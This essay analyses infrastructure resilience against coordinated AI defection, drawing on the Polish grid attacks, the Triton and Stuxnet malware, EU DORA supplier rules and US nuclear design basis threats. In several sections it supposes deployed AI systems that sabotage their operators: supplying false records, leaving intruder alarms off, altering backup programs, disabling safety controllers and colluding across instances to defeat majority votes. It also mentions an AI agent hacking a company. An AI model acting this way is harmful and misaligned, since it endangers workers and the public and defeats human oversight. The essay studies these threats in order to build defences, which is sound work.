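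The attackers damaged the controllers that local grid companies use to monitor and operate the wind and solar farms. The companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the attack did not affect the stability of the national grid, and would not have done so even if all 30 sites had stopped.

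The attackers again tried to delay the repair. They reset communication devices, changed the passwords and gave the devices unreachable network addresses. They also reset the firewalls, which destroyed most of the records of their actions. In two cases they disabled protection relays so that staff could not restart them. These were different relays from those the Ukrainian malware targeted, and CERT Polska does not suggest that the attackers planned to damage equipment during the restoration.

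The farms had different owners and locations, but each used the same make of firewall, which let anyone on the internet log in with only a password. CERT Polska had information that companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password might have given access to many farms. Most of the farms also had the same make of controller, with the factory passwords unchanged. The attackers also disabled controllers from a second maker at other farms, because those had factory passwords too.

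In Rausand's terms, the firewalls and passwords were the coupling factors. A planner who counted 30 farms and two controller manufacturers would have overestimated how independent the sites were. At some sites, the operator's computer had a different administrator password. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged.

Attackers had been stealing data from the large plant for months, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On 29 December they launched a program to destroy files across the plant's network. Antivirus software missed it, but a separate security product detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program after it had started on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed, and the plant's customers did not lose heat.

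Prevention saved the large plant, so its case provides little evidence about manual operation. It does show the value of a monitor that the attackers did not control, because the monitor still worked after they had obtained privileged accounts that let them move freely through the organisation's systems.

### The second Polish plant

In August 2026, CERT Polska disclosed that on the same day the attackers had also hit a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents. This attack did stop machinery, and CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the recovery in detail.

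At about 7 a.m. the attackers stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and the plant's process-water treatment system, and locked them with a password. This halted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. The attackers also cut off ten communication devices to slow the repair. Half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading saved copies of their programs. CERT Polska calls the outage short but doesn't give its exact length, and no customer lost heat or power.

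The attackers stayed in the plant's network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the staff started repairs. The staff were unaware of them and assumed a contractor's engineers had made a mistake, since maintenance work was under way. They reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others that day, and confirmed it in an investigation that took more than three months.

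This is good evidence for Jackson's claim that recovery can begin before the cause is known. The plant restarted even though the staff had the wrong explanation and an intruder was on the network. But the recovery erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not retrieve. It also succeeded partly because the attackers, who were still connected, did not stop the controllers again. CERT Polska describes no such attempt, and the attackers' last recorded step in the control system was probably a check on the damage. A more persistent adversary could have waited for the controllers to restart and then stopped them again.

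The attackers reached the heat plant through a backup connection. Substations often have a mobile-network router as a second link to the grid company in case the main one fails. The grid company ran a private mobile network for these links, and any device on it could contact any other. The attackers entered this network from a wind farm and crossed it to the plant. The extra link made each site less likely to lose contact through a random fault, but it also connected sites that would otherwise have been separate. According to CERT Polska, networks with this weakness were common in Poland and are probably widespread elsewhere.

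Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Analysts link this group to Russia's Federal Security Service, but ESET and Dragos attributed the attacks with moderate confidence to Sandworm, another Russian state group (The Hacker News, 2026). CERT Polska thought the similarities between the malware and Sandworm's earlier tools were too general to show who was responsible. ESET suggested that one group may have done preparatory work for the other.

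### Why the harm stayed small

The strongest evidence for fallbacks comes from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The attackers had months to prepare and knew that the power companies would try to recover. They disabled remote control, backup power and a telephone line, but customers had electricity again within hours. Recovery was possible without those tools because a person at a substation can close a breaker by hand.

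Poland's wind and solar farms are weaker evidence. They kept generating without a link to the grid company, as sites under local control should. But CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, so the farms may have kept running because the attackers didn't try to stop them, or didn't know how. The same caution applies to Ukraine, where the attackers opened breakers but did not try to wreck the transformers in 2015, and may not have tried in 2016 either.

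Restoring power also takes longer when more substations are attacked. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs an hour per substation, including travel. They can restore 30 substations in three hours, which is how long Kyivoblenergo's customers were without power. If attackers opened the breakers at 600 substations, the same crews would need 60 hours, even if nobody slept and no equipment was damaged. Checking the relays at each site might double that.

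Companies usually deal with this kind of staff shortage by borrowing workers. E-ISAC and SANS recommended arranging help from other utilities, contractors and government agencies, and keeping parts of the grid running as separate islands while crews repaired the rest. Neighbouring companies can send crews after an attack on three companies, but they would have few to spare if AI systems had defected at every company on the same day.

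### When the crews depend on the same AI

The attackers in Ukraine could not control the repair crews. A power company that relies more on AI might use it to take customers' calls, decide which substation to visit first, send out crews, maintain maps and confirm that a line is safe to switch on. If those systems took part in the defection, crews could still operate breakers by hand, but much of their information would come from the adversary.

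| What staff used or needed | What attackers did to it in Ukraine or Poland | What a defecting AI could do if it ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from customers | Jammed a call centre with calls | Answer politely and record nothing |
| Crews in the field | Nothing | Send them late or to the wrong site |
| Protection relays | Disabled two in Poland; built malware against them in Ukraine | Report that they work when they don't |
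| Saved copies of control programs | Nothing that kept the second plant's staff from reloading them | Alter the copies months beforehand |
| Software that detects intruders | Failed to get past it at the large plant | Leave the alarm off |

False information could do more harm than no information. When the Ukrainian control rooms lost their screens, the operators knew they could no longer use the software and switched to manual operation. An AI dispatcher that answered every question, most of them correctly, would give them less reason to stop using it. Staff at the second Polish plant believed a plausible innocent explanation for several stopped machines. A defecting AI that also wrote the maintenance records could deliberately supply such an explanation.

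Wrong instructions can also be dangerous. Before switching on a line, a crew has to know that nobody is working on it. In an ordinary outage, a dispatcher keeps track of that. If the dispatcher's records were false, a crew could electrocute colleagues a few miles away, and once crews suspected the records were false, they would have to inspect each line themselves.

The defection could still fail to stop them. Experienced staff know their own substations, can test a line with a hand-held instrument, and could call one another if the telephone network still worked. If an AI system sent every crew to the wrong place, staff would notice within an hour or two, and the company could ignore it after that, as the Ukrainian operators ignored their infected workstations. How quickly a few hundred people could then organise the work without it depends on whether they have ever done so.

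Most of the preparations are cheap compared with a spare power station. A company can keep printed maps and switching instructions at its depots, give crews radios that work without its network, and store copies of its control programs where no AI system can change them. It can also let local supervisors disconnect the dispatch system as soon as they suspect it is hostile. Companies would have to pay crews to practise working this way in ordinary years, when the dispatch software does the job better.

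## Triton, the malware that entered a plant's safety system

Safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants do much the same job as the grid's protection relays. A plant's ordinary control system runs the process from day to day, for example by adjusting the fuel to a furnace. The safety instrumented system acts only when a temperature, pressure or other reading becomes dangerous, and then it stops the process whatever the control system is doing. Many safety controllers also put the equipment into a safe state if they lose power or their processors fail, as Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains.

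In 2017 attackers planted malware in the safety system of Petro Rabigh, a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Schneider Electric made the system's controllers, which it sells as Triconex, so most researchers call the malware Triton. Haji's *Triton (2017)* describes it as the first attack to target a safety instrumented system.

### Three processors and a vote

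A safety controller can fail by missing a real danger, which can kill people, or by stopping a healthy plant. A needless stop costs money and can also lead to harm, because restarting a plant is risky. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, happened while staff were restarting a unit.

With two processors, an engineer can guard well against only one of these errors. If either processor can stop the plant, a fault in either may cause a needless stop. If both have to agree, a fault in either may leave a danger unanswered. Three processors that decide by majority guard against both errors. Suppose each has a chance p of giving the wrong answer, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong together, and the chance of that is

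3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million.

| Arrangement | Misses a real danger | Stops a healthy plant |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, either can stop the plant | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, majority decides | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

The controllers at Petro Rabigh used the last arrangement. According to Dragos, all three processors run the same program and vote on each result in every cycle. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service and keeps running, so a single flipped bit in one processor's memory does no harm. Automation World reported that US nuclear regulators had approved version 10 of the controller, the generation installed at Petro Rabigh, for uses that include shutting down reactors. The attackers had therefore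 entered a product with strong credentials for handling random faults.

### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which the US Department of Energy funded. Around the end of that month, they reached an engineering workstation in the plant's control system that was also connected to the safety controllers.

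The one remaining physical barrier was a key switch on each controller. When the key is in the "run" position, the controller doesn't accept a new program. Staff had left some keys in the "program" position while the plant was operating. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, which summarises US criminal charges over the attack, reports that the intruders noticed the difference and chose controllers with the key in the "program" position.

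In early June, an early version of the malware set off an emergency shutdown within minutes. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery was running again after a week. E&E News reported that Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests at the plant and then took the controller to their laboratory, but in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known*, the company says it was not on site and that the customer sent the processors to Schneider's laboratory in California. The processors had lost their memory when staff cut the power, so the laboratory could test the hardware but could not detect an attack.

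The intruders then stayed inside the network for two more months. Idaho National Laboratory counted 14 signs of the intrusion that staff had a fair chance of noticing before August, though such signs are easier to spot afterwards.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August the safety system stopped the process again. Control-room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or out in the plant. Idaho National Laboratory describes a complete shutdown by six controllers, but E&E News says two emergency systems shut down part of the complex and the malware had reached at least six controllers. Nothing was physically damaged, but the outage lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue.

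Engineers searched more widely this time and found the malware. The intruders deleted traces of their tools and kept their access even after the company changed its passwords. According to the US charges, they came back weeks later to look for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. Dark Reading's reporter presumed that they wanted to make the next recovery harder. That would fit the behaviour of the attackers in Ukraine, but nobody has established the motive.

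### What the malware could have done

The malware let its users replace a safety controller's instructions. In the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. The controllers protected burners and sulphur-recovery units. E&E News quotes Julian Gutmanis as saying that the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. Gutmanis reportedly led the team that Saudi Aramco, the oil company that part-owns the plant, sent to investigate after the August shutdown.

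Even with the protection switched off, an explosion would have happened only if something pushed the process into danger, either an ordinary fault or the attackers, who also had access to the control system. The attackers would also have needed to know where the plant had no other safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve. Dragos considered such an attack much harder than stopping the plant, and doubted that anyone could learn enough about the site by spying on its network alone.

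It is uncertain how close the attackers came to causing damage. Andrew Kling, a Schneider Electric director, said in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* that "a real attack probably never took place", because the malware was still in development when its own error exposed it. The security company FireEye found no final set of harmful instructions. Prosecutors, however, have charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute with attempting to damage the facility, though the allegations have not been tested at trial.

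### A mismatch between processors

FireEye published the best-known explanation of the August shutdown. It found that the controllers shut down safely after "application code between redundant processing units failed a validation check", as quoted in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*. This means the processors were supposed to hold the same program, and a comparison showed that they didn't.

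Other accounts support this. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Kling says the equipment detected a mistake in the malware and tripped the plant. The Department of Justice also says the malware caused a fault that led to both shutdowns. These sources are not fully independent, and Schneider Electric had an interest in showing that its product worked. But the sources agree that the attackers did not intend to stop the plant. The detailed explanation is less certain for June, because the evidence in the processors' memory was gone.

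A comparison meant to catch faulty hardware had therefore exposed an attack. After an ordinary fault in one processor, the other two would have kept running, so the malware probably disturbed more than one processor or the comparison itself.

The comparison worked only because the attackers had made a mistake. Suppose the program is set to cut the fuel at a pressure of 40 bar, and someone changes that to 400 in all three processors. At 60 bar, each processor reads the pressure correctly, applies the altered rule and votes to carry on. The vote is unanimous and the codes match. Voting compares the processors only with one another, so it can't detect that all three have departed from the engineers' original rule. In the beta-factor model, the shared fraction of this failure is 100%, and a hundred more processors with the same program would not reduce it.

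The controller's design, which stops the plant when anything looks inconsistent, still helped a good deal. The attackers had months of access and made at least two mistakes, and each time the refinery shut down instead of running without protection. An attacker has to get every detail right to disable such a system unnoticed. Power grid operators have no equivalent, because shutting down a grid to protect it cuts off power to its customers.

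The June shutdown also complicates Jackson's point that recovery can begin before anyone knows the cause. Petro Rabigh recovered in a week with the wrong diagnosis. The second Polish heat plant did much the same and came to no harm, but a refinery that restarts while intruders can still reach its safety controllers may be in more danger than one that stays shut.

Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, went further in hiding what it did. Ralph Langner's 2013 study *To Kill a Centrifuge* describes an early version that took over the system protecting the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them during the attack, so the operators' displays looked normal and the automatic alarms stayed silent while the pressure rose. A later version changed the centrifuges' speed and concealed the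 change. A second processor or a more attentive operator would not have helped if they had relied on the same false readings, but a gauge with no connection to the infected controllers could have.

### Safety engineers and security engineers

For decades safety and security specialists had worked to separate standards. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, relies largely on probabilities of failure. A system at its third level should fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, ranks protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand, from a careless insider to a skilled and well-funded group. A controller can rate very well under IEC 61511 and badly under IEC 62443.

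Safety and security engineering had begun to join before Triton, and the attack made the change more urgent. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already required companies to assess the security of their safety systems. In 2019 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a technical report on applying safety and security requirements together. A part of IEC 62443 from 2020 requires plant owners to separate safety equipment, physically or logically, from the rest of the network. Many plants had put safety and control equipment on one network, which saves wiring and lets operators see safety readings on their ordinary screens. Dragos had warned that this gives an intruder in the control system a direct route to the safety controllers.

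Schneider Electric's newer controllers were not vulnerable to the same attack, according to Dragos, and on the older model a key in the run position would have blocked it. But in March 2022 the FBI warned that attackers would probably continue to target safety systems of every make.

### One AI on both sides of the barrier

Plant owners who hand more work to AI could undo this separation without rewiring anything. Suppose a chemical company uses one AI system to run a reactor and to maintain its safety controller. Combining the jobs might seem natural because the shutdown limits have to change when the process does. The AI would know the reactor's weak points and have permission to change the limits, and it might also write the records of safety tests. The attackers at Petro Rabigh spent months trying to get this kind of access and never got all of it.

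Dragos found it somewhat reassuring that every plant's safety system is different, which makes an attack on one hard to repeat at another. That obstacle would matter much less in a coordinated AI defection, since each plant's AI system would already have information about its own site.

A more careful company might use separate instances for the two jobs, on separate networks. This would limit the damage from a stolen password or from one instance that malfunctioned by chance. But if both instances ran the same model, a situation that led one to defect might lead the other to defect too. Even without communicating, the first might let the pressure rise and the second might fail to act. Three instances that voted on each shutdown could correct one another's occasional slips, which often differ from copy to copy, but a shared intention to defect would pass the vote as easily as the altered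 pressure limit. Separately written programs might do better, to the extent that their faults differ.

Plant owners can avoid much of this problem by keeping AI out of the last layer of protection. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure, and a pressure switch wired straight to a fuel valve has no program that anyone could alter remotely. Such devices can't recognise every complicated hazard, so most large plants will still need programmable controllers. For those, a person can keep the key and leave the switch in the run position, but this gives little protection if that person turns the key whenever the AI asks for an update. An engineer would also have to compare the new program with a copy that the AI could not change, then test whether the valve closes.

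Even a perfect safety layer would mainly protect the people near the plant. Dragos thought an attacker could stop production far more easily than cause an explosion, either by tripping the safety system or by making operators doubt it. Defecting AI systems could do the same at many plants on the same day. Perhaps nobody would be hurt at first, but each owner would have to confirm that its safety controllers were sound before restarting. Petro Rabigh needed ten days, with help from Saudi Aramco's specialists, and later had to hire FireEye to finish removing the intruders. If the owners of dozens of refineries and chemical works asked for the same few experts at once, some would have to either stay shut, causing a long shortage of fuel or chemicals, or restart without protection they could trust.

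## Europe's rules on financial firms' technology suppliers

Since January 2025, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has required banks, insurers and stock exchanges in the European Union to plan for losing the companies that supply their software, computing power and data. It contains versions of redundancy, islanding, vendor diversity and the fallback mandate.

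The drafters of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) worried that a computer incident at any one of about 22,000 financial firms could spread to the rest and set off a run on deposits. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that outside companies caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual count under the act.

### Choosing a supplier and leaving one

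Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would end up with several contracts with that supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the risks of subcontractors and consider how the supplier's bankruptcy would affect the recovery of the firm's data. These checks suit cases where a supplier has an outage or runs out of money. The firm must compare alternatives and "may" adopt a strategy of using several suppliers, but it can decide that one is worth the risk.

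The firm must also have an exit plan for every critical function that an outside supplier supports. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move its data to another supplier or bring the work in-house without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service. The firm must test the plan and review it periodically. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves.

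The drafters had in mind a supplier that fails, gets worse or parts ways with its customer, but still does what its contract says, and the transition period is sensible for that case. If the supplier's AI system had turned against the bank, the same clause would keep that system processing payments while the bank tried to remove it, and the system might also be exporting the data. The act also requires contingency measures to keep the business running in the meantime, so a bank with a working alternative could cut the system off at once and argue about the contract later.

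### Backups, separate sites and cutting the network

The rules on backup and recovery come closer to addressing deliberate attack. All but the smallest firms must keep spare computing capacity and test their recovery plans every year, with scenarios that include cyberattacks and a switch from the main systems to the spare ones. When a firm restores data from a backup, it must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the ones that failed. Firms must also design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to stop a problem from spreading, which is a form of islanding.

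These measures would help against a defecting AI system, unless it also administered the recovery systems. A bank would also have to decide to switch to its spare systems, and it would have no reason to do so if a defecting payment system kept running while misdirecting a small share of the money unnoticed.

Slow sabotage would also reach the backups, because a backup copies false records too. The European Union requires firms to check and reconcile their data after an incident, including data they rebuild from outside parties. These checks are a good defence if the outside parties keep their own records. If one bank's ledger shows that it sent €4 million to another bank, and the other bank's ledger shows that it received €3 million, somebody will investigate, unless the AI systems at both banks are cooperating.

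Central securities depositories, the institutions that record who owns shares and bonds, must each have a second site far enough away to have a "distinct risk profile", so that one event doesn't hit both. The distance protects against floods, fires and power cuts, but not against coordinated defection by instances of one AI model running both sites.

### The nineteen named suppliers

European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They consider how much a large operational failure at the supplier would harm the financial system, which important firms rely on it, directly or through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), a statement from the EU's securities regulator and its sister authorities, the designation process began with the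 registers of contracts that financial firms must keep.

ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP, the telephone companies Deutsche Telekom and Orange, the data seller Bloomberg, and the data-centre operator Equinix. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but no company on the list mainly sells AI. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reported in December 2026 that this would probably change. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria, though he gave no date.

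Britain has a similar regime but had not used it by April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quoted the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, who could not understand the delay. A minister told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026.

Under the EU act, overseers examine how a supplier manages the risk it poses to its customers, including its security, the reliability of its services, its buildings and its recovery plans. An AI developer could do well on all of these and still sell a model that would defect, because even a well-run company may not know what its model would do in a situation it has never tested. Designating the developer under the act would still give supervisors a way to ask about this risk.

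### Tests by simulated attackers

One part of the act does test firms against a thinking opponent. Firms that supervisors select for their importance must have testers attack their systems at least every three years. The testers need expertise in threat intelligence (information about real attackers and their methods), and they attack the live systems behind several or all of the firm's critical functions. The largest banks must hire outside testers. Suppliers that support a critical function must agree in their contracts to take part, and if a test could harm a supplier's other customers, several financial firms can test that supplier together.

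The assumed attacker is therefore skilled and well informed, and can choose targets and combine several weaknesses. This models an adversarial failure much better than a list of single outages does. But the firm must control the risk that a test damages its data or interrupts its services, so testers might prove that they could reach the backups but would not destroy them. The test therefore shows little about how the bank would cope with losing them.

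The supplier also cooperates with the testers, and nobody plays a supplier whose own product is the attacker, as it would be in a defection. Testers who copy known attackers have few cases of hostile AI to copy. One is the OpenAI agent that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A harder exercise would give the testers every permission that the bank's payment AI has and ask them to stop payments and disable the fallback in the same hour. It would have to run on a copy of the bank's systems.

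### What supervisors have said about shared models

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used AI model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Traders who relied on AI might also together make markets less stable without intending to. In the terms used here, this is a common-cause failure.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, paid more attention to who supplies the models. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) noted that some global technology companies now sell both AI models and the computing power to run them. A bank could therefore depend on one company for both. The FSB found little use of generative AI for critical functions so far. Few of the authorities it surveyed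 in 19 jurisdictions collected data on whether AI was making firms' market behaviour more alike. The FSB also cited its earlier warning that misaligned AI systems, which it defined as ones not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits, could harm financial stability.

By 2026 the Bank of England and the FSB were more worried about attacks. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank said rapid advances in AI had increased cyber and operational risks. Andrew Bailey, who heads both bodies, called the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern for the global financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Someone planning for coordinated AI defection would want much the same preparation,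 although Bailey was writing about attackers using AI.

The FSB's advice on agents comes nearer to treating the AI system itself as the problem. Reuters' *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that 52% of financial-sector respondents to a Cambridge survey were actively adopting agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. The board's draft advice suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version, in October, dropped this idea and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The advice covers what one firm's agents might do, but not agents at many firms acting together.

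EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes European Central Bank research that found a shared supplier poses risks even if firms use its models for different jobs. One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could go wrong on the same day if both use the same model.

### A bank with two suppliers

Suppose a bank uses one supplier's AI system to check and release payments, and keeps a second supplier's system as a backup. The suppliers have different owners, and staff practise the switch every year. This appears to exceed what DORA requires, but both suppliers may have built their products on the same base model or may rent computers from the same cloud company.

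| What goes wrong | One base model, two clouds | Two base models, one cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The main supplier goes bankrupt | Backup works | Backup works |
| The main supplier's cloud has an outage | Backup works | Both stop |
| The developer withdraws the main supplier's model | Both stop, unless the backup supplier has its own copy | Backup works |
| The main supplier's model defects | Backup may defect too | Backup works, unless the other model joins in |
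| AI systems that run the main supplier's cloud defect | Backup works, unless the defection spreads | Both stop |

The contract shows only the bankruptcy row, where the bank is safe under both arrangements. The cloud risk exists even without an adversary. According to CNA, a Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours the next month.

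prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, offers a precedent for requiring a second supplier. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Defense Department required that at least two factories be able to make each critical chip. This protected the military if it lost a factory. But when two factories make the same chip, a flaw in its design reaches the customer from both. A bank whose two suppliers use one base model has bought this sort of protection.

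The act requires the bank to look into subcontractors that support critical functions, so it could discover a shared base model by asking. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that models from different developers can also share flaws if their data and training methods are similar. Contracts would not reveal that similarity.

### The value of being able to leave

Little public evidence exists on how long it takes a bank to replace an AI supplier in a hurry, or what it costs. The closest recent case involves Anthropic's Mythos model, which the US administration at one point restricted to US nationals, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*. A European bank that had built a service around Mythos would have had to do without it, whatever its contract said about a transition period. Such orders are a good reason for exit plans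 even if no AI system ever defects.

Exit plans also reduce the evidence a bank needs before it acts. Suppose sabotage of its payments would cost the bank €200 million, and an unplanned move to another supplier would prevent that loss but cost €50 million. The move is worthwhile only if the chance of sabotage is above 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. If practice has cut the cost of switching to €1 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%, so the bank can switch on a suspicion and investigate afterwards. This is a strong argument for exit plans against a deliberate adversary, because early evidence of defection would probably be weak.

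The calculation depends on the backup not joining the defection. If there were an even chance that it would join, switching would prevent only half the expected loss, and the threshold would double to 1%, which is still low enough to act on. If the backup were certain to join, switching would achieve nothing, and the bank would need people who could release urgent payments by hand.

A second supplier also weakens the first one's bargaining position. If only one company can run a bank's payments, it can raise its price or resist an inspection, and the bank's managers will hesitate to switch off its AI even when they distrust it. With a tested alternative, they can reject the company's terms or switch off the AI. If both suppliers depend on one developer's model, much of that power passes to the developer, with whom the bank may have no contract.

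Each firm writes its exit plan separately, which is a weakness when many firms leave the same supplier at once. Twenty banks might all name the same replacement company when it has room for only three. A supplier's bankruptcy could cause such a rush, and so could a defection that frightened all of one model's customers at the same time. Supervisors are better placed than any bank to see this in advance, because they can ask each firm for its register of contracts and its exit plans and count how many name the same replacement.

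## Design basis threats at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators in the United States describe in advance the attacker that every power plant must be able to defeat, whereas the testers who attack European banks choose their methods from what they know about real criminals. The regulators keep these security rules separate from their rules on accidents, and a plant must satisfy both.

### The rules for accidents

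The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Designers must show that a reactor would survive a list of accidents, such as a break in the largest pipe of its cooling system. Under the single-failure criterion, they must also assume that one component of a safety system fails during the accident and show that the system still does its job. If one pump is enough to cool the reactor, the plant needs at least two, each with its own power supply. The criterion resembles the N-1 rule for power grids, except that the assumed failure happens during an emergency.

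The criterion protects poorly against a flaw that a component shares with its backup. Twice in one week in February 1983, the safety system at the Salem plant in New Jersey signalled a reactor to shut down, and the reactor kept running. Two breakers should have cut the power that held up the control rods. Either one would have been enough, but both stuck because the same part in each was poorly maintained. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, which worked because the manual control also energised a second coil in each breaker that the automatic signal didn't use. In 1984 the commission required plants to add equipment, separate from the usual shutdown system, for handling a reactor that fails to shut down.

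Software raised the same problem in a worse form, because an error in a program affects every channel of the safety system that runs it. A 1993 commission policy required applicants to assume that such an error disabled every channel at once, and to check how each accident on the plant's list would then unfold. If the plant could no longer perform a safety function, it needed a diverse backup, meaning another way to perform the function that was unlikely to have the same fault. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that didn't depend on the safety computers. In 2023 the commissioners began letting applicants use risk estimates to justify other solutions.

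The 1993 policy comes closer to planning for an adversary than most accident rules do, because designers assume that the fault occurs, however unlikely, and stays hidden until the worst moment. But it requires only that the backup differ in design. An AI system with permission to operate both the digital system and its backup could disable both, even if they shared no code, but it could not disable a switch wired directly from the control room to the breakers.

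### The rules for attackers

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, requires plant owners to prepare for an armed assault from outside, a threat from inside, a truck bomb, a boat bomb and a cyberattack. The outside attackers have military training, automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, and know which equipment to attack. They may come as one group or several, from different directions. Someone who works at the plant may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. Facilities that hold material suitable for a nuclear weapon must prepare for a nearly identical threat aimed at stealing it.

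Security planners also count failures differently. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains that mock attackers aim for "target sets", each of which is the minimum equipment that an attacker would have to destroy to cause a release of radioactive material. Suppose a reactor has three cooling pumps, any one of which is enough. Under the accident rules, designers check whether the reactor survives the loss of one pump, but under the security rules the three pumps form a target set, and guards must keep attackers from destroying all of them. Redundancy still helps, because attackers must reach three rooms under fire while the guards need to save only one pump.

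### Choosing the attacker

The commission's staff rely on reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies because the commission gathers no intelligence of its own. They review the threat twice a year and recommend changes to the commissioners. According to GAO, they screen each weapon or tactic that terrorists have used, first dropping any that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For the rest, they consider what kind of group used the weapon or tactic, whether it was used in a stable country or a civil war, how often it has been used, how easily others could obtain it, and whether the target was as well guarded as a nuclear plant.

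NRC staff analysed group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks to decide how many attackers to assume, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains the rule that the commission issued after the attacks of September 2001. Some members of the public wanted the number to match the 19 hijackers of that day. The commission disagreed, noting that one official report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings. GAO reported that the staff also thought a larger group would be more likely to be discovered before it could strike.

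The NRC keeps the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the truck bomb in documents that only people with clearance and a need to know can read. It can change these details as the threat changes, as long as they stay within the general wording of the public rule. Critics called this secret rulemaking. The NRC replied that the public text contains everything that legally binds the plants.

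Design basis threats have been in the regulations since 1979, according to the NRC, and have expanded mostly in response to attacks. The commission added truck bombs after two incidents in 1993, the bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle's intrusion at a nuclear plant. In April 2003, 19 months after the September 11 attacks, it ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a bigger truck bomb. The 2007 rule wrote similar requirements into the regulations and explicitly added cyberattacks to the threat. It also deleted the word "individual" from the passage on inside help, so that the threat could include help from more than one employee.

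### What the guards need not defeat

Under 10 CFR 50.13, a nuclear plant does not have to defend itself against an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The commission adopted this rule in 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Since then it has relied mainly on a different limit, under which the design basis threat covers only attacks that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, whoever sends the attackers. The armed forces and police are responsible for anything beyond that.

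The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat because stopping an airliner takes missiles that private guards can't have. About 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule asked for steel-beam shields or similar barriers around reactors. The commission refused, and relied on airport security to prevent such an attack and on the plants to limit the damage.

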